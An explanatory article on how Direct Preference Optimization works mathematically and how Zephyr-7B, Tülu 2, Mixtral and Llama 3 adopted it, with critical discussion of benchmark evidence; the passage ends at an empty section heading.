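# How Direct Preference Optimization was adopted in language model post-training

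## What does DPO do, and what does it take to run?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a human or AI rater preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the method in May 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization*, as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Within a year, developers had used it to train open models such as Zephyr-7B and Tülu 2, and Meta had used it for Llama 3.

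The usual argument for DPO is that it is easier to use than RLHF, the older procedure. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

### RLHF with PPO

Developers first train a language model on a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this stage, the model may continue a question with more questions. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. They normally start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT requires someone to write answers as good as the ones the model should give, and it includes no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people can often compare two answers more easily than an expert can write a good one. Each comparison produces a preference pair, which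 consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

RLHF takes a roundabout path from these pairs to a better model. The developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

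$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Only the difference between the scores matters, and the DPO derivation depends on this.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The model being trained, known as the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training program subtracts a penalty where the policy has drifted from a reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. A value model predicts the scores, and PPO reinforces answers that score higher than predicted and discourages those that score lower. PPO clips each update to keep it small. The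 policy then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

PPO therefore normally uses four models: policy, reference, reward and value. *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in Hugging Face's open-source post-training library TRL, lists a separate argument for each. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes, so four of that size occupy 56. PPO trains the policy and value models, so those two also need memory for gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The reward and value models can be smaller than the policy, and in 2023 TRL's PPO trainer attached the value function to the policy as an extra output layer, which removed the need for a separate value model.

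PPO also needs monitoring while it runs. Hugging Face advises users to watch the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the previous one. The ratio should stay around 1, and a value of 2 or 0.1 means that the updates are too drastic. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the instability to the value model, which estimates the expected score. A poor estimate makes the updates noisy, and the value model can be hard to train.

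### How the reward model drops out

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities lie from the reference model's, and β sets the price of that distance. PPO climbs towards the maximum by trial and error. But the maximum has an exact formula, which was known before DPO:

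$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$, called the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation, so the formula had been of little practical use.

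Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two language models can supply. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, and abbreviate its scaled log ratio as

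$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Fitting this model to the observed preferences by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, an average over all the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with a scaled log ratio in place of the reward. This substitution explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and the term "implicit reward" for $\hat r_\theta$.

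Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution does not restrict which rewards the method can represent. Any reward function can be put in the log-ratio form by adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences it predicts nor the optimal policy. The proof concerns only the optimum, so DPO and PPO may still arrive at different models from a finite set of pairs, because PPO keeps getting scores for answers the policy has just written and DPO learns only from the answers in the dataset.

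Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarizing Reddit posts, and answering single questions from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters.

### A worked example

A language model computes an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The result is tiny, so programs work with its logarithm. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −50 before training. The policy and the reference model are still identical, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Every pair starts at this loss, however good or bad the model is.

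After some training, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one has −55. The log ratios are +2 and −5, a difference of 7. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.7 and the loss is −log σ(0.7), about 0.40.

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows the more the implicit rewards favor the rejected answer. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.33 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is 0.7 higher than the rejected one's, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly have less influence as that gap widens. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

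With β = 0.5, the same movements would give a margin of 3.5 and a loss and weight of about 0.03 each, so this pair would have almost no further effect on training. A higher β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert adds that the dataset and β together fix in advance how far DPO will move the model, whereas reinforcement learning updates the model using fresh samples, and some developers adjust the penalty during training.

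Suppose instead that the chosen answer goes from −42 to −44 and the rejected one from −50 to −59. The log ratios are −2 and −9. They also differ by 7, so the margin is again 0.7 and the loss is again 0.40. But the model is now only about one-seventh as likely as before to produce the answer the rater preferred.

This happens in practice. Lambert shows a DPO run on the small open model Olmo 1B in which the margin widens while the chosen answer's log-probability can drift down. The 2026 edition of *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for DPO in TRL, describes the margin as typically growing through suppression of the rejected answer. When both answers lose probability, other answers gain it, and the loss has no term to control which ones. Those answers may be better than either of the original two, or worse. PPO, by contrast, would sample and score some of them. One remedy is to add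 an ordinary SFT term on the chosen answer, as Meta did for Llama 3.

### Memory and sampling

DPO keeps two models in memory, the policy and the reference, and trains only the policy. In the 7-billion-parameter case above, the weights take 28 gigabytes, compared with 56 for PPO with four full-size models. DPO also needs one set of gradients and optimizer averages instead of the two PPO needs.

Each PPO training step also has to generate answers token by token, with a pass through the model for each token. DPO trains on existing answers, so the model can process a complete answer in a single pass and return the probabilities of all its tokens. DPO therefore needs no generation or scoring during training, and no value model.

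DPO still needs answers to train on. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, the reference model generates two answers per prompt and people label them before training begins. In a math example from Schmid's *How to align open LLMs in 2025 with DPO*, a script has the model attempt each of 5,000 problems four times and drops any problem that yields no usable pair. Schmid's ready-made dataset holds about 1,900 pairs. DPO moves the sampling out of the training loop, which saves the most when a team can reuse a public dataset. The answers in a reused dataset come from a different model, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the chosen answers first to bring the reference model closer to the data.

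### TRL's DPOTrainer

Most of this machinery reached users through Hugging Face's TRL library. A developer names a model and a dataset, creates a `DPOTrainer`, and calls its `train()` method. Each row of the dataset has a `prompt`, a `chosen` answer and a `rejected` answer. In Hugging Face's toy example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Rows can also hold whole conversations, tool calls or images.

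The trainer converts the text to tokens and by default cuts sequences off at 1,024. It then needs four log-probabilities per pair, those of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. According to the November 2023 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the program joins the two answers into one batch because one pass is faster than two when the model is spread over several GPUs. The remaining steps are subtraction, multiplication by β (0.1 by default) and a log-sigmoid, which Lambert writes in four lines of code.

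During training, the program logs the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the margin between them, and the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher reward. The logged rewards distinguish the two cases in the worked example, which have the same margin of 0.7. The chosen and rejected rewards are +0.2 and −0.5 in the healthy case, and −0.2 and −0.9 in the other. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* described a rising margin as a sign that the model is "generating better responses over time". This was an overstatement, because the margin is measured only on the pairs in the dataset. A user who watches only the margin will miss a falling chosen reward and won't see what the model now writes on its own.

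Memory use can be reduced further because the reference model never changes. The trainer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the entire dataset beforehand and then remove that model from memory, so only the model being trained stays loaded. This does not work with a streamed dataset or with the variant of DPO that updates the reference model at intervals.

The other option is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of added weights, called the adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, so one copy can serve as both policy and reference. But if the SFT stage also used an adapter, switching it off removes the SFT as well, leaving the wrong model as the reference. Hugging Face suggests either merging the SFT adapter into the weights first or loading it twice under different names and training only one copy.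 It also suggests a learning rate of about 1e-5 for adapters, ten times its default for full training.

Users can now choose the loss. In November 2023 the trainer offered two, the original and a hinge loss, and by 2026 Hugging Face listed fifteen. One of these, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared distance from a target gap of 1/(2β) between the log ratios. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would reduce the gap of 7 in the worked example, while DPO would keep widening it. Another option allows for a known share of mislabelled pairs, and another divides by answer length to counter a bias towards long answers. Users can also combine several losses, including the SFT term on chosen answers, and weight each one.

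### From pull request to stable core

Kashif Rasul contributed the trainer, and Quentin Gallouédec later refactored it. It first appeared in TRL version 0.5.0, whose release notes, *v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*, mistakenly call the method "Direct Policy Optimization". The release list on piwheels' *trl* page dates that version to 2 August 2023, just over two months after the paper.

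Hugging Face's TRL library, short for Transformers Reinforcement Learning, once centred on PPO. In *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of the library's first stable release on 31 March, Hugging Face includes DPO in the core it promises to keep stable, along with SFT, reward modeling and two newer reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and GRPO. PPO is now in the experimental part. In its history of the field, Hugging Face describes reinforcement learning as becoming central again after DPO, with programs that check answers replacing learned reward models. On the project's page, *TRL*, Hugging Face calls DPO "popular" and says Llama 3's developers used it in post-training. The announcement reports 3 million downloads a month, but that figure covers more than 75 methods, and Hugging Face gives none for DPO alone.

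In August 2023, people using the trainer still needed a good dataset and settings. According to Lambert, many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, most supposedly aligned open models had only had SFT, and nobody found data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn. Zephyr-7B, trained with TRL, was one of the first resulting models.

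## How did Zephyr-7B and Tülu 2 turn DPO into an open recipe?

Hugging Face's H4 team released Zephyr-7B in October 2023. The next month, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington released Tülu 2, using Zephyr's DPO settings to train models of up to 70 billion parameters. Both teams published their data, code and settings, so anyone with enough hardware could repeat the training.

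### Zephyr's data

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set out to turn Mistral 7B, a small open model from Mistral AI, into a chat assistant without human raters. Stronger models supplied both the example answers and the preferences, an approach known as distillation.

For SFT the team used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues generated with GPT-3.5. The first model, trained on the whole collection, made capitalization mistakes and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization in the data and filtered out unhelpful replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues. They trained the final model on these for one pass.

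The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset Cui, Yuan and colleagues describe in *UltraFeedback* (2023). They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random for each prompt, each wrote an answer. The pool of 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. In a separate pass, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it a single overall score. Cui and colleagues used the scores to train a reward model, then ran PPO with it.

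DPO trains on pairs, so Tunstall and colleagues kept two of the four answers. They marked the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They picked at random instead of always rejecting the worst answer because they wanted more varied pairs, with answers that were harder to tell apart.

### Settings and cost

Zephyr's DPO stage used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7, batches of 32 pairs and three epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was unusually low, at one-fortieth of the 2e-5 used in the SFT stage. Lambert, a co-author of both the Zephyr and the Tülu 2 papers, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that a lower learning rate seemed to be a large part of what made DPO work, though he suspected something about UltraFeedback helped too.

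Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. The cost was low partly because Cui and colleagues had already done the expensive work of generating about 256,000 answers and having GPT-4 score each one.

### Zephyr's results

Tunstall and colleagues relied mainly on two chat benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and the score is the percentage for which GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

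Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored lower than the Llama model, at 90.60 percent to 92.66, but each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gap could be chance.

The MT-Bench result made Zephyr famous, but it is weak evidence for DPO because Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat-70B were built on different base models. Mistral AI's chat version of Mistral 7B, which had SFT but no preference training, scored 6.84, about the same as Llama-2-Chat-70B.

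GPT-4 also both scored the training pairs and graded the benchmarks, so a model that had only learned GPT-4's preferences would do well on the benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues call this their main limitation, and note that GPT-4 is known to favor long answers and models distilled from it. Lambert went further in Interconnects and suggested counting this overlap as a form of test contamination that is hard to measure. GPT-4's preferences partly match people's. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the answer that humans preferred 67 percent of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

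Human votes offer a more direct check. In Chatbot Arena, run by the research group LMSYS, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The December 2023 ratings in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) put Llama-2-70B-chat at 1069 and Zephyr at 1045. This 24-point lead means that the Llama model should win about 53 percent of their matchups, a narrow margin given that it has about ten times as many parameters.

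Zephyr's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, has a simpler flaw. Tunstall and colleagues reported 57.4 for Zephyr and 44.9 for Llama-2-Chat-70B. But Zephyr had trained on the test questions and GPT-4's judgments of which answers were better, because Cui and colleagues had put all of TruthfulQA's questions into UltraFeedback. The Tülu team discovered the overlap and left TruthfulQA out of its comparisons with models trained on UltraFeedback. Ai2 and the data-labelling company Argilla later published cleaned versions of the pairs, but the original set had already spread. In a Hugging Face thread titled *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked the developers of another model whether theirs had the same problem.

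### What the ablation isolates

To find out which stage did the work, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways. Each stage lasted one epoch.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback's pairs | 7.00 | 86.1 |

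DPO without SFT did very badly, at least partly because the model never learned the chat format. In one sample, it answered a riddle about a race correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers.

The last two rows compare models that had the same first stage and then trained on the best answers in UltraFeedback. Only the DPO version also learned from the rejected answers, and it scored 0.81 points higher on MT-Bench and 7.5 points higher on AlpacaEval. Imitating the best answers alone, as in the third row, made the model worse than it was after the first stage. Some of that decline may come from the SFT learning rate, which was 40 times the DPO rate.

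DPO's benefit is smaller when compared with SFT alone. After one epoch of DPO, MT-Bench rose by 0.36 and AlpacaEval by 0.4 points, the latter well within its standard error of 1.2. Tunstall and colleagues describe both increases as large, which is not true of AlpacaEval. The released model, trained with three epochs of DPO, reached 90.6 percent on AlpacaEval, about five points above SFT alone.

They chose three epochs by comparing the MT-Bench scores of several combinations of SFT and DPO epochs, so they tuned the model on the same benchmark they used to report its success. Lambert notes that differences of this size on MT-Bench are often thought to be noise.

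### Overfitting and bad labels

As a side effect of the extra epochs, Zephyr practically memorized which answer in each pair was the chosen one. The training log in Hugging Face's model card for *zephyr-7b-beta* shows a training loss of around 0.5 throughout the first epoch. The loss fell to around 0.1 when the model began to see the same pairs again, and it was below 0.01 by the end of the third epoch.

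On pairs held out from training, the loss rose instead, from 0.53 after one epoch to 0.75 after three. The loss is 0.69 before DPO begins, so by this measure Zephyr ended up worse than it started. The share of held-out pairs it ranked correctly fell only slightly, from 83 percent after the first epoch to 78 percent after the third, but its errors became much larger.

During Zephyr-7B's DPO training, the probability of the chosen answers fell as well. Their average implicit reward on the held-out pairs ended at −4.5, which with a β of 0.1 means that their log-probability fell by an average of 45. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 83, so the margin grew even though both answers became less likely.

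Tunstall and colleagues were surprised to find that the overfitting did not hurt the chat scores, since a developer who saw a log like this would normally stop after one epoch. One likely reason is that the held-out loss is computed on answers written by other models, whereas the chat scores measure the quality of Zephyr's own answers. Longer DPO training did lower the scores when the SFT stage had lasted more than one epoch.

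Label errors also mattered less than one might expect. Argilla reports in *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* that some answers in UltraFeedback had a scathing critique but the maximum overall score of 10. It narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Tunstall and colleagues write that they ranked answers by mean score, but Argilla also found the faulty overall scores in Zephyr's published pairs.

Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the averages of GPT-4's separate ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of them. It then repeated Zephyr's DPO stage with no other change. The resulting model, Notus, scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and 91.4 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.34 and 90.6 percent for Zephyr. Either DPO tolerates a lot of disagreement about which answer is best, or these benchmarks are too coarse to show the improvement.

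### Tülu 2 takes the settings to 70 billion parameters

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their SFT data was a mixture of 326,154 examples, some written by people and some by models. For DPO they used UltraFeedback with Zephyr's β, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Almost everything else was different, including the software (they did not use TRL) and the hardware (Google's TPUs).

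The Tülu 2 team was surprised that the settings carried over to all three model sizes. The 70B run took about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, and the team describes it as the first stable demonstration of DPO at that scale. According to Lambert, it was also the team's first 70B run to converge. The first two epochs each added four or five points on AlpacaEval, and the third added very little.

| Test | 7B: SFT → DPO | 13B: SFT → DPO | 70B: SFT → DPO |
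|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |
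| Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

The average covers AlpacaEval, MMLU, GSM8K, TydiQA and tests of reasoning, coding and toxicity. These results are better evidence about DPO than Zephyr's win over Llama-2-Chat-70B, because each comparison is between the same model before and after DPO. AlpacaEval scores rose at every model size, by 8.5 to 11.2 points. Knowledge and math scores barely changed, and Ivison and colleagues conclude that DPO does not significantly change a model's capabilities.

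The MT-Bench score did not improve at 7B. It fell from 6.30 to 6.27 according to the paper, or to 6.29 according to the *Model Card for Tulu V2 DPO 70B*. At all three sizes, the coding and math grades went down after DPO, though at 13B and 70B large gains in role-play and in extracting information from text outweighed this. The drops may be noise, since each category has only ten questions and the separate math and coding tests show no consistent decline, but the gains were clearly not in math or code.

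The 70B model's overall average fell by 1.7 points, entirely because of TydiQA. Without that benchmark, the average would have risen by about one point, entirely because of AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop on TydiQA to training data that was mostly English. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the 7B model, trained on the same data, lost only 1.9 points on TydiQA. Longer answers may be part of the explanation. TydiQA measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, so extra words lower the score. Answers on AlpacaEval became about 40 percent longer at 13B and 70B, but only 15 percent longer at 7B.

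The AlpacaEval gains are also harder to interpret because the answers got longer, and GPT-4, which judges the benchmark, tends to favor longer answers. Tülu 2's answers were still fairly short for the time, however. Zephyr's averaged 2,721 characters, almost twice the length of those from the 7B Tülu model with DPO, yet Zephyr scored only about one point higher on AlpacaEval in the same tests.

In the Arena, LMSYS rated the 70B Tülu 2 model with DPO at 1105 and Llama-2-70B-chat at 1069, which means the Tülu model should win about 55 percent of head-to-head comparisons between them. Both models started from the same Llama 2 base, so Ai2's post-training did at least as well as Meta's with human voters. LMSYS listed no rating for Tülu 2 without DPO, so the ratings don't show how much of this result came from DPO and how much from the SFT data.

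### Toxic answers

Ivison and colleagues also tested models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups. A classifier labelled 64 percent of Zephyr's outputs as toxic, compared with 0 percent for the Llama-2-Chat models.

Tunstall and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. They trained Zephyr for helpfulness and did not work on safety. When they asked it to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer. In the model card, Hugging Face also reported that removing the "in-built alignment" of the datasets raised the MT-Bench score, and warned that the model is likely to produce problematic text on request.

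The 7B Tülu model went through the same DPO stage, and its toxic outputs fell from 7.0 to 0.5 percent, so DPO itself was not to blame. Most of the improvement had come earlier, when SFT reduced the figure from the Llama 2 base model's 77 percent. Lambert traces Zephyr's result to the filtering of UltraChat, which removed replies in which the assistant disclaimed having emotions or opinions. Zephyr's different base model may also have contributed.

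UltraFeedback could not be relied on to make up for missing safety data, because GPT-4 had not scored its answers for safety. The 2026 paper *Helpful or Safe?* used other models to score 500 UltraFeedback answer pairs. Two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen answer higher in 73 and 75 percent of pairs. A safety-scoring model did so in only 45 percent, slightly below chance.

### The missing comparison with PPO

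Ivison and colleagues picked DPO because it was simple to implement, and praised it for avoiding the engineering complexity of PPO. They trained no PPO models themselves and left a comparison of the two methods to future work, which the Tülu team took up in 2024. The closest comparison available was Xwin-LM 70B, a PPO-trained model also based on Llama 2. It scored slightly higher than Tülu 2 on AlpacaEval (95.8 to 95.1) and lower on MT-Bench (7.53 to 7.89). Its developers had used different data and published few details, so the scores give no reason to prefer either algorithm. Tülu 2 did show that a team could run DPO on a 70B model, with settings borrowed from a model a tenth of the size, and get a good chat model on the first serious attempt.

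That was enough to make the recipe popular. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits Zephyr with starting the wave of DPO models. The preference pairs have stayed in use longer than the models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) still uses UltraFeedback, pairing the best answer with a random other one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the original pairs as a baseline for newer ways of selecting data. Training on them with DPO raised a model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the benchmark, by 0.072 and left its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, practically unchanged.

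Commercial developers were harder to convince. When Tülu 2 came out, Lambert had not yet heard of any company selling access to a model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried the method and decided against it.

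## Which large labs took up DPO, and what reasons did they give?

Mistral AI, Meta and Alibaba all reported training chat models with DPO between December 2023 and December 2024. Meta, which gave the fullest reasons, found that DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better, and considered PPO-style algorithms less stable and harder to scale. By 2026, most published recipes for leading open models no longer listed DPO, and their developers relied on reinforcement learning and distillation instead.

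### Mixtral 8x7B Instruct

The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B on 11 December 2023, weeks after Tülu 2. It is a mixture-of-experts model that processes each token with two of the eight blocks of parameters in each layer, so it uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chat version, Mixtral Instruct, was trained with SFT and then DPO on "a paired feedback dataset".

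Mixtral Instruct scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo (8.32) and well above Llama-2-Chat-70B (6.86). In the Chatbot Arena ratings of 22 December 2023, it had 1121 points, 11 more than the 70B Tülu 2 model, which corresponds to winning about 52 percent of matchups between the two.

Jiang and colleagues cover this training in one paragraph. They don't say who or what judged the preference pairs, how many there were, or which β and learning rate they used. They also give no score for the model after SFT alone, so readers can't tell how much DPO contributed. Mixtral's base model already matched or beat Llama 2 70B on most tests.

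Mistral AI said little about why it used DPO. Its release announcement, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), gives "careful instruction following" as the only purpose of SFT and DPO. Safety was evidently not the aim, since Mistral AI warns that the model will follow any instruction unless a prompt tells it to refuse. Mistral AI sold access to Mixtral through mistral-small, one of its API endpoints. Shortly before, Lambert had known of no company selling access to a DPO-trained model.

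### Llama 3 begins with both PPO and DPO

Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in April 2024. Its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), listed SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as the post-training methods. Rejection sampling means generating several answers to a prompt and keeping the best for SFT. DPO was the only one of the four methods that Meta had not used for Llama 2.

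Meta did not explain how DPO and PPO fitted into its training process. Lambert guessed that DPO came before PPO, but thought each of the two models might have used only one. Meta credited both algorithms with large gains in reasoning and coding. It said that a model sometimes produces the right line of reasoning without being able to select it, and that training on preferences teaches it to do so.

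In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which included a model with 405 billion parameters, and described its training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Meta no longer used PPO. It trained its models in six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO.

### One round of Llama 3's post-training

Each round began with human annotators holding conversations with the models, typically of about four turns, and comparing answers from two different models at each turn. They rated the preferred answer as marginally, slightly, clearly or significantly better. They could then improve it by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix, so some prompts had three ranked answers. General English made up 82 percent of the comparisons and coding 7 percent. As the models improved, Meta made the prompts harder.

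Meta then trained a reward model on the preference data collected up to that point, keeping only pairs in which the annotator had chosen one of the top two ratings and discarding pairs with similar answers.

Meta used the reward model to choose answers for SFT. For each prompt, Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 answers from its best current chat model and kept the one with the highest score. It combined these answers with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data, then fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the mixture. Fine-tuning the largest models took 8,500 to 9,000 steps.

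Meta then ran DPO with a β of 0.1, the same as Zephyr's, and a learning rate of 1e-5, 20 times Zephyr's. It used mainly the latest batches of preference data. The best models from earlier rounds had written the answers in those batches, so the answers were closer to what the model in training would write. At the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. The improved models then supplied answers for the next round of comparisons.

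Zephyr and Tülu 2 had each gone through SFT and DPO once, using a fixed set of answers from other models. Meta replaced its preference pairs as the model changed, which made them much closer to on-policy data. It also kept a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, but used it only to select training data. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the result as a complex recipe with simpler optimizers.

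DPO could reduce the computation in one stage of Llama 3's post-training, but Meta still had to pay annotators and generate many answers per prompt. It used millions of human-written instructions and preference judgments. Lambert had estimated that the preference data for Llama 2 alone cost about $10 million.

Llama 3 can read up to 128,000 tokens at once. SFT on short examples alone damaged that ability, but DPO on short examples did not, as long as the SFT model already handled long texts well. Meta suspects this is because DPO ran for fewer steps than SFT.

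### Two changes to the DPO loss

Meta's first change was to leave formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These are special tokens in a chat model's output that mark who is speaking and where a message ends. Meta found that including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. The tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO tries to make the same token more likely in one and less likely in the other. Meta hypothesized that this conflict caused the failures.

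The other change was an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2. Leaving aside any adjustment for answer length, the loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The added term is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer. It rises when that answer becomes less likely, which plain DPO can allow. In the earlier worked example, two outcomes had equal DPO losses. With the added term, the outcome in which the chosen answer lost probability would have a loss 0.8 higher than the other. Meta also says the term helped the model keep the desired format.

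Meta does not specify whether it divided the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which anyone copying this setting needs to know. Without division, the new term would initially push up the chosen answer's log-probability four times as hard as DPO does. Dividing would reduce that push to about one-seventieth of DPO's for an answer of 284 tokens, the average in Meta's preference data.

### DPO for safety and images

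Meta also used DPO to teach Llama 3 when to refuse. The preference data included adversarial prompts, which try to elicit harmful answers, and borderline prompts, which look similar but deserve a helpful reply. The borderline prompts were meant to keep the model from refusing too often. Meta adjusted the mixture for each model size.

For these safety pairs, Meta found it particularly effective to make the two answers nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that the numerical representations of their content had almost no similarity. Meta also preferred clear contrasts in its general data, where it discarded similar answers. The Zephyr team, however, had wanted some pairs to be hard to tell apart, and Meta published no figures that settle which approach is better.

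Meta also used DPO on an experimental version of Llama 3 that could interpret images. To create some of the rejected answers, Meta had a language model insert subtle mistakes into good ones, such as a wrong object or a calculation error. Meta also updated the reference model every few steps, as a moving average, instead of always keeping it frozen. In every iteration, the DPO model did better in human evaluations than the SFT model it started from, though Meta doesn't report by how much.

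### Meta's reasons for choosing DPO

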